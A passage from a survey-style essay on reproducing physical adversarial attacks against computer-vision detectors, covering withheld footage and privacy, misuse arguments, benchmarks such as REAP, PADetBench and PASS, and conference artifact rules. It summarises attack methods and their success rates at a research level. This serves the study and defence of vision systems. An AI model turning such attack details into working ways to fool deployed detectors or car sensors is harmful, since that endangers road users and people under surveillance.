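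$$\frac{p\,b}{p\,b+(1-p)\,c}$$

Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a paper's claim, and an attempt to rebuild the attack would fail 95% of the time if the claim were false. Let b be the chance that the rebuild fails even though the claim is true. If the team had to guess at the pattern and the settings, b might be 50%, and a failure should lower the reader's confidence only to 55%. With the original materials, b might fall to 10%, and the same failure would lower the reader's confidence to 20%. The inputs are invented, but released materials matter mainly because they lower b by letting a team find and remove faults in its own rebuild.

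A team with access to the materials can do this in stages:

| Check | Original materials needed | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Score the original footage again | Footage, labels, trained detector and scoring code | A mistake in the published count |
| Run the new team's detector on the original footage | Footage and labels | A difference between the two detectors |
| Print the original pattern and film it next to the rebuilt one | Pattern file | A flaw in the rebuilt pattern |
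| Film the original shirt or sign next to a new print | The object itself | A difference in printer, ink or fabric |

The order is useful because the first two checks require no printing or filming. For example, the artifact for *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack that uses a printed umbrella to lure a camera drone closer, contains recorded videos of the physical tests and the scripts to evaluate them. It leaves out a live rerun because that would require the drones and the umbrella. Outsiders can check how the team evaluated those videos, but not whether a newly printed umbrella would work.

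If all four checks agree with the paper and the attack still fails in new places, the original result was probably correct but does not generalize. If scoring the original footage by the original rules gives a different figure, the published figure is wrong, even if the attack works well elsewhere.

When a rebuilt attack fails and the original materials are unavailable, researchers can rarely tell whether the fault lies in the original attack or in the copy. Niederhut could not tell why his copies of three clothing patterns failed, although his own patterns worked in the same test. A failure is even harder to interpret when the replication has no working attack for comparison or includes only a few runs.

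Such a failure can still show how hard the attack would be for someone who has only the paper, though not how hard it is for the attack's designers. Hamon and Junklewitz argue that the effort they needed should lower the estimated threat from GRAPHITE, because an attacker would face the same obstacles and might confuse a classifier just as well by altering a sign at random.

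## Reasons for withholding data, and what can be shared instead

Some researchers deliberately withhold materials to make an attack harder to copy. The two reasons attack researchers have given in print are the risk of misuse and agreements with affected manufacturers. Other videos of people have been withdrawn for documented privacy reasons, and privacy presumably deters some attack teams from releasing data too. Proprietary data, the work of preparing a release and the wish to stay ahead of rivals may also be reasons, but these are inferences, because about 90% of the papers without available data in Olszewski and colleagues' count gave no reason.

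### The people in the footage

A volunteer who agrees to walk down a hallway in an adversarial shirt for an experiment has not necessarily agreed to let strangers keep the video for decades, and passers-by may not have agreed to anything. The best argument for never publishing the footage is that a team cannot take it back if someone objects later.

DukeMTMC is a set of surveillance videos that researchers recorded at Duke University to study how to track people across several cameras. They filmed on one day in March 2014, when they knew students would be walking between classes, as Security Sales & Integration reported in *Facial Recognition Software Developed at Duke Linked to Chinese Surveillance Programs*. The videos show over 2,000 people, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), and several Chinese surveillance companies and two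 military academies tested software on them or on datasets derived from them. Duke took the dataset down in 2019, and its review board faulted how the researchers had collected and released the videos.

Researchers kept using DukeMTMC after Duke withdrew it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about a fifth of the papers that cite the dataset or its derivatives. Papers from 2020 in this sample used the data 73 times, which suggests around 370 uses overall in the year after the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original files, but two derived datasets with the original images were still online. The official website was gone, so nobody could learn from it that Duke had withdrawn the data, or why.

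Conferences and researchers later treated DukeMTMC differently. In 2020, reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, liked a paper that used the dataset, but the conference accepted it only on the condition that the authors remove those results, state that nobody should use the dataset any more, and reproduce all their findings on other data. Other papers continued to use DukeMTMC for comparisons. *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect* (2021) tests a defense on it, and *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) ranks methods on it to keep the comparison fair, while noting that Duke had retracted it.

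A team that respects the withdrawal therefore lacks a result that its rivals can report. This is tolerable in this field because other large collections of pedestrian images exist, but footage of a particular adversarial shirt has no such substitute. If a dataset must be removed, *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends leaving a page in its place with the reasons for removal and the original description, so that readers of older papers can see what data was used for testing.

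Asking for consent to publication before filming would avoid much of the problem. For *BadPatch* (2024), 20 participants helped photograph nine adversarial T-shirts in places such as a cafeteria and a subway station, with ethics approval. The team presents the 1,131 labeled photographs as a resource for other researchers. Volunteers' consent does not cover bystanders, so a team filming in a subway station would still have to keep them out of the picture or blur them.

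### Blurred faces

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) point out in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* that a person whose face is blurred may still be recognized by gait, clothing or body shape. Hiding the whole body would prevent this, but it would also hide any adversarial pattern printed on the person's shirt.

Blurring faces may also change what a detector does. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on altered images and tested them on the originals. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, blurring the faces barely affected how well a model outlined people (average precision was 34.9% instead of 35.0%). On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average precision for drawing boxes around people fell from 55.7% to 50.3%. The difference probably has to do with the number of faces blurred, since the face detector found one for 64% of the people in COCO but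 only 25% of those in Cityscapes. A shirt test is more like COCO, because the wearer usually faces a camera a few meters away.

Someone rescoring a team's footage would instead run an already trained detector on blurred frames. *DisguisOR* (2023), a study of operating-room recordings, tried this with a face detector, and blurring made it far less accurate. Hiding only the head even measurably affected how well programs located people's hips. A person detector should lose less accuracy than a face detector, since it can also use the rest of the body. But the blur could push a wearer's score from just above the detection threshold to below it, and the missed detection would then count as a success for the shirt.

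Only the authors can measure this error, because only they have both versions. Let c be the share of frames in which blurring changes the outcome, and let s be the success rate. Then

$$|s_{\text{blurred}}-s_{\text{original}}|\le c$$

Suppose a shirt hides its wearer from the detector in 570 of 1,000 original frames. After the team blurs the footage, the detector misses the wearer in 30 more frames but finds the wearer in 10 of the 570. The success rate rises from 57% to 59%, and c, the share of frames whose result changed, is 4%. If the team published c with the blurred footage, outsiders could check the original rate to within 4 percentage points, though they would have to trust the team's figure for c. The team would also need to publish c and the blurred footage for the control recordings.

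Blurring faces may affect comparisons between methods less than it affects their exact rates. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had little effect on programs that recognize the same person in different pictures, and did not change how the methods ranked. The study did not test attacks, so it is only weak evidence that the same would hold for adversarial clothing.

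### Attacks on face recognition

The case for withholding footage is strongest for attacks on face recognition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 papers in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. In a typical experiment, researchers put adversarial glasses, a sticker or a mask on a volunteer, take photographs, and run them through an open-source model or a commercial service. The photographs are biometric data that other systems could use to identify the volunteer, and blurring the face would make them useless for the experiment, which tests whether the face is recognized.

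The authors can still publish the system's output for each photograph. A face-recognition system converts a face into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and measures how similar two vectors are. A table could give this similarity for every photograph, along with a code for the volunteer, the distance, the lighting and whether the volunteer wore the attack. Readers could then apply a different threshold, subtract the system's ordinary mistakes, and see whether the attack worked on all the volunteers or only on one. The table should leave out the feature vectors, since the system identifies people by them.

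The same solution works for person detectors, whose boxes and scores take up little space and contain no images. Releasing them with the frame order and the labeled positions of the people would allow most of the recalculations described in earlier sections. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels and the choice of frames, and they could not run a new detector without the images.

Some of the digital results in this field rely on data that is no longer officially available. According to the survey's list of datasets, at least seven of the papers used MS-Celeb-1M, a cleaned version of it, or VGGFace2, and the creators of both original collections have withdrawn them.

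### The misuse argument

The argument for releasing nothing because of possible misuse assumes that the material would give attackers something they lack, that the added harm would exceed the scientific benefit, and that no partial release would be good enough. How well these assumptions hold depends on the material.

Concern about helping attackers rarely justifies withholding test footage. A video of someone in an adversarial shirt is not a printable file of the pattern, which the paper usually shows anyway. A sharp frame might yield a better copy than a figure in a PDF, and the footage also shows at which distances the attack fails. These are small advantages for an attacker, and the footage is the best way for others to check the success rate. If a team worries that the footage shows the pattern too clearly, it can publish the detector's output instead. Recordings that show how to set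 up special equipment are an exception, and the team could cut or cover those parts.

*The printable pattern.* The original file gives attackers some advantage, since copies made from published figures have done poorly in some tests, but how much depends on the target. A pattern computed against a research detector from 2019 is of little use against a current security camera, and most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt failed on commercial cars. Later researchers need the file for a fair comparison. The argument for withholding it is much stronger when the pattern is known to fool a product in use, at least until the manufacturer has fixed the product.

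Code that generates patterns is more dangerous than any one pattern, because an attacker can use it to compute new patterns for new targets. The successful rebuilds of RP2 and FTE suggest that skilled attackers could also write the code from the paper, so withholding it mainly delays them. It protects better against people without those skills. Defenders need the code too, since a defense tested only on old patterns may fail against one computed to defeat it.

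Researchers disagree about whether to release attack code publicly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), on attacks that use only a model's final answer, announces a public release. It argues that keeping a model's inner workings secret gives a false sense of security, and that exposing this is worth the risk. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), on an attack against traffic-sign recognition, also comes with code and demonstration videos. *Customization under Fire* (2026), on sabotaged add-ons for image generators, offers its attack code only to verified researchers and platform security teams. *MAGIC* (2024), on adversarial patches against driving systems, lists access control for verified researchers among its safeguards.

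Usage licenses offer little protection against criminals, and even ordinary users often ignore them. The license of MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found that just 3 of 21 online repositories with models trained on it carried the same restriction. Requiring people to apply for access is a stronger barrier because the authors know who has the material. However, *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that authors still cannot enforce their terms once someone else holds a copy.

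Requiring researchers to apply for access also lets authors decide who may check their work. In 2017, the team behind the altered stop signs sent full-resolution videos to its critics. But another team could ignore such a request, and a student who has left the university may never see it. A team can still publish its scoring code and restrict the rest, because the code only counts detections and is useless to an attacker.

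The misuse argument is most convincing for designs of equipment that interferes with a sensor, because building and aiming the equipment is often the hardest part of the attack. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on such attacks and defenses, reports that attacks with lasers, strong light or infrared are hard to align and aim, and that the feasibility of feeding false points to a laser scanner depends heavily on the equipment. Publishing a tested design would remove much of that difficulty, and the manufacturer may be unable to change the sensors in cars it has already sold.

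Zhang, Luo and colleagues released only part of their material. Their artifact contains their diagrams of how sensor errors spread through a vehicle's software, the prompts they gave to language models, and the source code of three demonstration attacks. It leaves out exploit code and implementation details that would make a physical attack easier to reproduce. The demonstrations need no special equipment because the code inserts the error directly into public driving data. In one, the code keeps switching the label of a nearby object between "car" and "motorcycle", and after half a second the vehicle's software discards its record of that object's movement. In another, a one-second delay in the laser scanner's data makes the system miss a vehicle 10 m ahead.

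Anyone can rerun these tests with simulated errors without learning how to build an attack device. The team lost little by this compromise because its paper is mainly a survey, and the team doesn't claim to have attacked a real vehicle. If a paper's main result is that a device fooled a car, a simulated error shows only what would happen if the device worked. Such a team could publish the sensor data it recorded during the attack. Others could then check the effect on the software, but not whether a second team could build the device.

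Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers use published research code, so the size of the harm remains a guess. However, in Rani and Rossow's collection of artifacts from the four leading security conferences, other people had copied 71% of the GitHub repositories. The figure does not show what they did with the copies, but it means authors who change their minds could rarely undo a release.

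### Agreements with manufacturers

When researchers find that an attack works on a commercial product, they usually tell the manufacturer before they publish. They have good reason to withhold some details for a while, because car owners cannot fix the fault themselves and a manufacturer is more likely to cooperate with researchers who do not publicize it immediately.

Under such an agreement, Wang and colleagues listed five car models but did not say which ones their four test cars were, and they covered the car in their published photograph. They call this the minimum anonymization needed to protect the companies. It might not stop a determined attacker, who could rent all five models and try the signs on each.

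The paper includes pictures of the attack patterns, including those behind the two successful combinations, but omits which car each pattern fooled. Someone who wants to cause an accident would gain little from either piece of information without the other. Withholding the match between pattern and car is therefore sensible, although it makes replication harder.

The agreement also makes it harder to release footage, because the outcome of each run appeared on the car's display, and a video of the display could reveal the car's model. Even without images, Wang and colleagues' table of results gives the outcome of every run, since each combination they tested succeeded either always or never. They also announced that they would release their code and data.

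A team could wait to publish the car's name and the videos until the manufacturer has fixed the problem, but then outsiders cannot check the result while it is attracting the most attention. After the fix, the car may no longer fail, and the videos could be the only remaining evidence that it ever did. The team should therefore store them safely from the start, along with a note of the car's software version.

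A fixed release date is also better than an open-ended condition, because a release that depends only on someone proposing defenses may never happen. According to *Customization under Fire*, even the artifact evaluation committee will receive the materials only after the paper is accepted or someone has proposed defenses.

### Proprietary data, cost and competition

A company that has filmed thousands of hours of traffic may let researchers test an attack on the recordings but not share them, because competitors could then use data they had not paid for. This reason is legitimate, but there is little direct evidence that it explains why attack footage goes unreleased. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) concedes that private datasets may bring a competitive advantage, but it is about huge collections of images and text for training models.

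The owner could keep such recordings and run other people's models on them. An outsider would send in a detector and receive its success rate, or send in a pattern for the owner to paste into the frames. This would allow fair comparisons without releasing any images. However, outsiders would not be able to spot wrong labels or badly chosen frames, and the owner may be a rival with an interest in the result. Someone would also have to run the service for years.

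The work of preparing a release is easy to overestimate. The six months spent collecting and labeling the *BadPatch* photographs included several rounds of improving the attack. A team has to film and label its test footage anyway to calculate a success rate, so a release mainly adds blurring, storage and writing instructions. Software can save much of the rest automatically. Shrestha and colleagues archived the settings and random seed of every computation in their study of printed decals.

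They also documented four faults in their procedure, each of which had produced a believable wrong value instead of an error message. In one case, the software failed to read the camera's field of view from a photograph and used an assumed value without warning. Recording such faults takes time and may be embarrassing, but another team with the same software would otherwise repeat them.

Wanting to keep a research lead is also understandable, especially for a small group that has spent months filming and plans a second paper. This justifies withholding the training videos more than the test videos, because rivals gain more from the training videos, into which they can paste their own patterns. A team could therefore publish the test videos with the paper and the training videos a year later. Until then, others could check only the physical success rate.

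## Shared test sets and simulators

A team that cannot release its own footage can still test an attack or a defense on shared material. Researchers have built three kinds: photographs of printed patterns, real scenes into which a program can insert any pattern, and simulated scenes. They solve different parts of the problem of comparing results, and they differ widely in how closely their results match those of physical tests.

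### Photographs of printed patterns

APRICOT, which Braunegg and colleagues published in 2020, contains over 1,000 annotated photographs of real scenes that include a printed adversarial patch. AdvT-shirt-1K, the set of T-shirt photographs from *BadPatch*, shows people alone and in groups, some of ten or more. Its labels mark the patches as well as the people, so researchers can also check whether a defense locates the patch correctly.

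These collections suit tests of defenses and new detectors, because both take finished pictures as input. Two teams that run their detectors on the same photographs work with the same people, poses, lighting and printing errors. Researchers can't use the photographs to test a new attack, because the old pattern is already in them. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) criticize APRICOT for not letting researchers change the pattern, its size or its position.

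A fixed set is also an easy test for a defense, because it contains no patterns computed to get around that defense. Of the eight papers on defenses for self-driving cars that Shen and colleagues surveyed, only three included tests with attacks adapted to the defense.

Old patterns also become less useful as detectors change. The *BadPatch* team pasted patterns digitally onto people in the INRIA photographs and ran several detectors. The adversarial patterns in this table all target YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of a 2020 detector, and the figures are success rates:

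| Pattern | YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv10s | YOLOv12s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadPatch* | 79.1% | 25.5% | 27.8% | 21.0% |
| *DAP* | 46.0% | 32.9% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| T-SEA | 56.8% | 48.7% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Plain gray patch | 30.0% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 12.3% |

The *BadPatch* pattern's effect, corrected for that of a gray patch, falls from 70% on its own target to 10% on YOLOv12s. The age difference between the two detectors explains only part of the drop, because the pattern did almost as badly on the full-size YOLOv4, which belongs to the same generation as its target. The pattern is tuned to one model, and replacing that model with any other weakens it. T-SEA, designed to work on many models, did slightly better on the newer detectors.

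A good score on old photographs therefore does not show that a detector is robust. *BadPatch* computed a new pattern for YOLOv12s that succeeded 63.7% of the time. The models that Liang and colleagues tested likewise resisted older shirts much better than patches computed for those models.

### Inserting a pattern into a real photograph

To score a new attack, researchers need scenes without a pattern and a realistic way to add one. Hingun and colleagues started with Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of 20,000 street photographs from around the world that comes with the outline of every traffic sign. Their benchmark, REAP, covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 of these photographs. For each sign, it includes the data that a program needs to draw a patch roughly as the camera would have recorded it. The team obtained the data in four steps:

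1. **Type and size.** A classifier predicts the type of sign. The team gives each type a standard size from US road guidelines, which lets it specify patches in inches instead of pixels.
2. **Shape.** A program takes the sign's outline, fills in any dents left by objects in front of it, and fits an ellipse. If the ellipse fits badly, the program fits a polygon. If the shape contradicts the predicted type, a person checks the sign.
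3. **Perspective.** The program picks four reference points on the sign, such as four corners of an octagon. It then calculates the transformation that moves these points from a flat, front-facing sign to their positions in the photograph. The same transformation gives the patch the right position, size and slant. Triangles have only three corners, so they get a simpler transformation.
4. **Lighting.** The program finds the pixel value that is brighter than 20% of the sign's pixels and the value that is brighter than 80% of them. The lower value is β, and the difference between the two is α.

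A patch pixel with value P then becomes

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

Suppose the two values on a shaded sign are 0.1 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so a white pixel in the patch darkens to 0.4 and a black one brightens to 0.1. The whole insertion is differentiable, so an attacker can also use it to compute a pattern that works in many real views.

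The team checked all the annotations by eye and corrected the mistakes. To measure realism, it photographed 11 real signs in four settings, each with and without a printed patch. It then digitally inserted the patch into the photograph without one and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The inserted patch's corners were typically off by 1.13 (presumably in pixels) with the full perspective transformation, and by 1.72 when the patch was only moved and resized.

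This test shows that the inserted patch looks much like the printed one, but not that a detector misses the same signs in both versions, which matters more for a success rate. The standard sizes are also approximations. If a real sign is 24 inches wide but the program uses a width of 36, a patch labeled as 10 inches wide is actually under 7.

Hingun and colleagues then compared REAP with the kind of simulation that earlier teams had often used. In the simpler version, a program rotates a drawing of a sign by up to 15 degrees and pastes it at a random place on a background photograph. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong label, and only signs that the detector recognizes without the patch count. These are the success rates against three ordinary detectors, with the signs grouped into 11 types:

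| Patch | Detector | Simple simulation | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 by 10 inches | YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| 10 by 10 inches | DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | YOLOF | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | DINO | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple simulation overestimated attacks by different amounts, and its results for individual sign types had no clear relationship to those in REAP. Researchers therefore cannot rely on it for rankings either. Hingun and colleagues conclude that success in simple simulations does not predict success under more realistic conditions.

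Lighting explains much of the gap. When the team left out the lighting step, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 points against Faster R-CNN. Without that step, a patch can look bright in a dim street, an advantage that a printed patch would not have. The team also computed the patterns differently, using drawings for the simple simulation and 50 photographs per sign type for REAP. Fooling a detector on one drawing is easier than fooling it on many real signs, so the gap reflects how the team computed the patterns as well as how realistic the pictures were.

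Hingun and colleagues also conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. Their results support this for the small patch but hardly for the two large ones, which succeeded more than 80% of the time. They argue that patches so large would attract attention. An attacker might also do better with more than 50 photographs.

REAP fixes the main problem with private footage, because any team can score its own pattern and an older one on the same signs, provided the older pattern or the code to recompute it is still available. REAP can't test how printing affects a pattern, or how a pattern performs on cloth that folds. Because it consists of separate photographs, it also can't show whether an attack would hide a sign the whole time a vehicle approaches it.

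### Inserting rival patterns into the same video

*Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) applied the same idea to video. The attack targets models that recognize what a person is doing or predict what the person will do next. The attacker sticks a printed texture on an object in view, and the texture has to work as the object and camera move.

For their own recordings, the team filmed each action with no texture, with a printed adversarial texture, and with a plain white patch of the same size in the same place. Software can easily follow the white patch from frame to frame and work out which parts of it a hand or an arm covers. It can then replace the patch with any other texture:

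$$\tilde{x}_t=(1-M_t)\,x_t+M_t\,W_t(\delta)$$

Here x_t is frame t of the recording, and W_t(δ) is the texture δ warped to fit the patch's position in that frame. M_t is 1 for pixels where the texture is visible and 0 elsewhere. The checkerboard that Xu and colleagues filmed for their T-shirt had the same purpose, though their warp could also follow wrinkles in cloth.

Xia and colleagues projected six teams' textures, including their own, into the same recordings. They also printed two of them, their own (TARA) and one made with an older method (EOT), and filmed these. The table gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong for one model, V-JEPA2-L:

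| Task | Texture | Projected | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | TARA | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| Predicting the next action | EOT | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Recognizing the action | TARA | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| Recognizing the action | EOT | 21.2% | 23.1% |

In all four cases, the projected and printed rates are within 2.5 points of each other, and TARA leads both times by either method. This is the closest match between digital and physical results for any resource in this section, but it is partly luck because the samples are small. The projected rates for predicting actions correspond to 24 and 22 successes in 74 clips. The printed rates are consistent with 9 and 8 successes in 28 clips, or 18 and 16 in 56. The match could easily have been ten points worse, and the samples are too small to establish TARA's lead over EOT.

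The team prepared another 933 clips from two public video collections in a similar way, choosing a flat surface in each clip and tracking it. When the tracking fails, the program leaves the frame unaltered. In the clips of people working in kitchens, about a quarter of the sampled frames had no usable position for the texture, sometimes because the surface was out of view. Tracking failures probably lower the measured success rate of every attack, but they affect the same frames for every texture, so they have little effect on how the textures rank.

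The formula has no term for lighting, which was the most important factor in REAP. In a separate digital test, the team found that brightness changes had little effect on its texture, but strong blur weakened it. Other textures could be more sensitive to light, which might make their projected rates less accurate.

### Simulated scenes

A simulator can repeat a scene exactly with a different pattern, and the simulated people in it have no privacy to protect. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built one of the earliest shared sets of this kind, AttackScenes, for *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*. It has 20 virtual scenes, half indoors and half outdoors, each with 18 cameras and three levels of brightness, which gives 1,080 pictures of every pattern.

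The team put patterns on the clothes and accessories of a virtual person and ran the Faster R-CNN detector on pictures of that person. With patterns on eight areas, the detector recognized a standing person in only 7% of the pictures, compared with 98% without any pattern. With three older attacks, which the team recomputed under the same training setup, it recognized the person in 70% to 85% of the pictures. Much of the new attack's lead came from simulating how cloth stretches. Without that step, the detector recognized the person in 66% of the pictures.

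Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, took this approach much further. The current version of their benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In the main experiment, each attack appears in 7,200 pictures that combine ten kinds of weather with different places, distances and camera angles. The pictures are identical for every attack except for the pattern, and a set without any pattern serves as the control. Lian and colleagues define the success rate as

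$$1-\frac{R_{\text{attack}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

where R is the share of people or vehicles that the detector finds, with and without the attack. This is the corrected rate described earlier, written in terms of detections instead of misses.

The benchmark includes several of the clothing attacks whose published success rates nobody could compare, among them the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues, the patch by Thys and colleagues, and the texture by Hu, Huang and colleagues. Most attacks on person detection had success rates below 20%, and the texture did best. Success rates for attacks on vehicle detection varied more, from under 20% to over 70%.

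The original results could still be correct despite these low rates. Lian and colleagues suggest that their detectors are more robust than the original targets and that their conditions are more demanding. They also tested most of the patterns on detectors other than those the patterns were designed for, so the benchmark largely measures how well an old pattern works on other models. This helps readers judge whether a published pattern threatens current systems. Ranking the methods behind the patterns would require using each method to compute a new pattern for the same detector.

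### Simulated drives

The PASS platform of Shen and colleagues simulates the rest of the car as well. A detector's output goes to a tracking program, which keeps a record of objects for a while after the detector stops detecting them. Other programs then plan the route and control the brakes. The platform can therefore measure whether the car stops at a stop sign, not only whether the detector detects it.

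Shen and colleagues rebuilt three attacks that hide stop signs (RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter) and tested each in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. The attacks looked strong when judged by single frames, and ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 m. But RP2 and SIB never made the car run the stop sign. ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph and failed at every speed from 15 to 30 mph. The car had usually detected the sign from farther away, and the tracking program still had it in memory.

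No collection of photographs could have produced this result, and a physical version would have required hundreds of drives. The result also fits the later tests by Wang and colleagues on commercial cars, most of which kept detected signs in memory and were not fooled. However, the outcome depends on the settings of the tracking program, and a car that discards signs sooner would be easier to fool.

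### How closely simulations match physical tests

Huang and colleagues repeated their AttackScenes experiment with volunteers, a camera and five real places. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN still recognized the person, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Areas with a pattern | Standing, virtual | Standing, real | Sitting, virtual | Sitting, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 67% | 70% | 76% |
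| 7 | 37% | 59% | 74% | 54% |
| 8 | 7% | 17% | 46% | 22% |

Patterns on eight areas worked best in both settings, and clothes with ordinary pictures had almost no effect in either. Huang and colleagues conclude from these similarities that AttackScenes is suitable for studying physical attacks, though the rates differ by 6 to 28 points. The simulation overstated the attack's strength on standing people and understated it on seated people when seven or eight areas had a pattern. In the simulation, sitting down also largely prevented the strongest attack from working, but the photographs did not confirm this.

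The physical and virtual results also differed greatly for people in motion. In videos of volunteers who walked toward the camera and changed posture, the detector recognized them in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. In the virtual scenes, it recognized a walking person 4% of the time. Motion blur, which Huang and colleagues found to weaken the patterns, may explain part of the difference. AttackScenes can therefore distinguish a strong attack from a useless one, but its percentages are poor estimates of physical success rates.

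Shen and colleagues checked PASS by driving past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times and comparing the detections with those on a similar simulated road. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They consider this sufficient for testing attacks of this type.

A correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, not whether they have the same values. Suppose a simulated attack hides a sign in 90%, 60% and 30% of frames at three distances, and the real one in 45%, 30% and 15%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every simulated rate is double the real one. The 20 drives also involved a single attack and checked only the detections, not whether a real car would have stopped as the simulated one did. The commercial-car tests are better evidence on that question.

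Lian and colleagues offer a small quiz as evidence that PADetBench is realistic. They show readers a set of pictures, all of them simulated, and ask which ones are simulated. The quiz shows that a game engine can fool people, but adversarial patterns exploit details that people ignore. A better check would be to print a few of the 23 patterns, photograph them at the distances and angles used in the simulator, and see whether the attacks rank in the same order as they do there.

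### Availability and use

REAP, AttackScenes, AdvT-shirt-1K and PADetBench all had public web addresses when their papers appeared. Shen and colleagues said they would release PASS in full, and Xia and colleagues have promised to release their recordings and annotations. Neither an address nor a promise guarantees that the files are available today, as Crowder and colleagues showed when they found empty repositories and broken links.

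A simulator is harder to preserve than a folder of photographs because it depends on other software. PASS requires a separate driving simulator and considerable computing power. Over 100 teams entered a hacking contest that used an early version of PASS. Two of the five winning teams later suggested offering it as an online service because of the hardware it required. Shen and colleagues planned such a service for groups without suitable machines.

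The contest is a clear example of outsiders using one of these resources. Papers that introduce newer benchmarks mostly cite the older ones to explain why those are inadequate. In 2019, Huang and colleagues presented AttackScenes as a standard for fair comparison. Four years later, Hingun and colleagues objected that virtual scenes take a lot of work to build and are less realistic, and they created REAP. Lian and colleagues cite REAP but built their own benchmark in CARLA. Xia and colleagues cite APRICOT and REAP as collections of still images that cannot support tests on video. Citation counts would therefore overstate how many teams test on this shared material.

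Each team had a sensible reason to build its own benchmark, since a test set of traffic signs doesn't help someone who studies shirts or video. But attacks scored on different benchmarks still cannot be compared.

The difficulty of physical experiments does not fully explain this fragmentation. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, February 2026) examined attacks that alter an image file directly, without a patch, and so need no printer, camera or volunteers. Winter and colleagues found it nearly impossible to compare the existing methods thoroughly because teams had used different datasets and had limited the size of their changes in different ways. Some teams also reported a success rate, while others reported a drop in average precision.

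Their own benchmark applies the same rules to all the attacks. It scores misplaced boxes separately from wrong labels and uses two measures of how visible the image changes are. They found that recent attacks carry over poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer type of neural network. The choice of detectors can thus change how dangerous an attack appears, even when every team uses the same images and scoring rule.

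## Rules and proposals for releasing data and full recordings

Other researchers depend on a paper's authors to release its recordings, because public test sets cannot replace them. The leading security conferences increasingly push authors to do so. USENIX Security accepts a paper only if its authors share their data and code or give a convincing reason for withholding them, while other conferences mainly award badges for sharing. USENIX's list of materials includes datasets but does not mention video of physical tests.

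### What the conferences require

For its 2027 security symposium, USENIX requires every submission to include an "Open Science" appendix that describes the paper's artifacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors cannot provide them. USENIX counts source code, datasets, models, benchmarks and scripts as artifacts if reviewers need them to evaluate the paper's core contributions. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload the files anonymously, and may not change them afterward. If the paper is accepted, they must publish everything that can be public, and an artifact evaluation committee checks that they have. The first authors under these rules were due to hear back on December 3, 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect.

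USENIX accepts several reasons for keeping an artifact private, including license restrictions, the risk of misuse and harm to the people studied. Even then, it asks authors to show the artifact to reviewers in confidence if they can. Authors may withhold it from reviewers only if something like a legal constraint or a confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing it, and they have to explain the omission. Confidential review would suit footage of volunteers, because reviewers could watch the uncut video without it being made public.

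USENIX's 2026 call for papers let authors withhold material to stop people from using an attack "before defenses are deployed", so that reason no longer applied once a defense was in use. The 2027 call mentions only "adversarial risk" and sets no such limit, so a team could cite the same risk indefinitely.

USENIX also stated in its 2026 call for artifacts that authors must submit an artifact or lose the paper if reviewers reject their reason for withholding it. A valid reason for withholding one item does not excuse withholding the rest, so a team with a proprietary dataset still has to release its code. The files must be in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, not on GitHub or a personal website, which should reduce the number of dead links. Authors can put sensitive files in a permanent archive that lets them decide who gets access.

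In 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) left more to authors, who decided what their artifact contained and which badges to apply for. To receive a badge, they had to put the final files in a permanent repository. CCS set up an evaluation committee in 2023 but published no badges or reports that year, according to *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 paper template for CCS has an "Open Science" appendix, like the one at USENIX. NDSS also evaluates artifacts, and its results appear in the table below.

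All four are security conferences, but much of the work on adversarial clothing appears at vision conferences. A team that does not want to share its footage can also choose where to submit.

USENIX invited replication papers in 2026, including studies of why a replication had failed, but dropped the category for 2027. Researchers who rebuild several attacks could still present the work as part of a systematization paper, a kind of survey that may include new experiments. A careful test of a single adversarial shirt would be hard to place there.

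### The three badges

Conferences award separate badges for artifacts that are available, that work, and that give the published results. USENIX Security's *Badges* defines them as follows:

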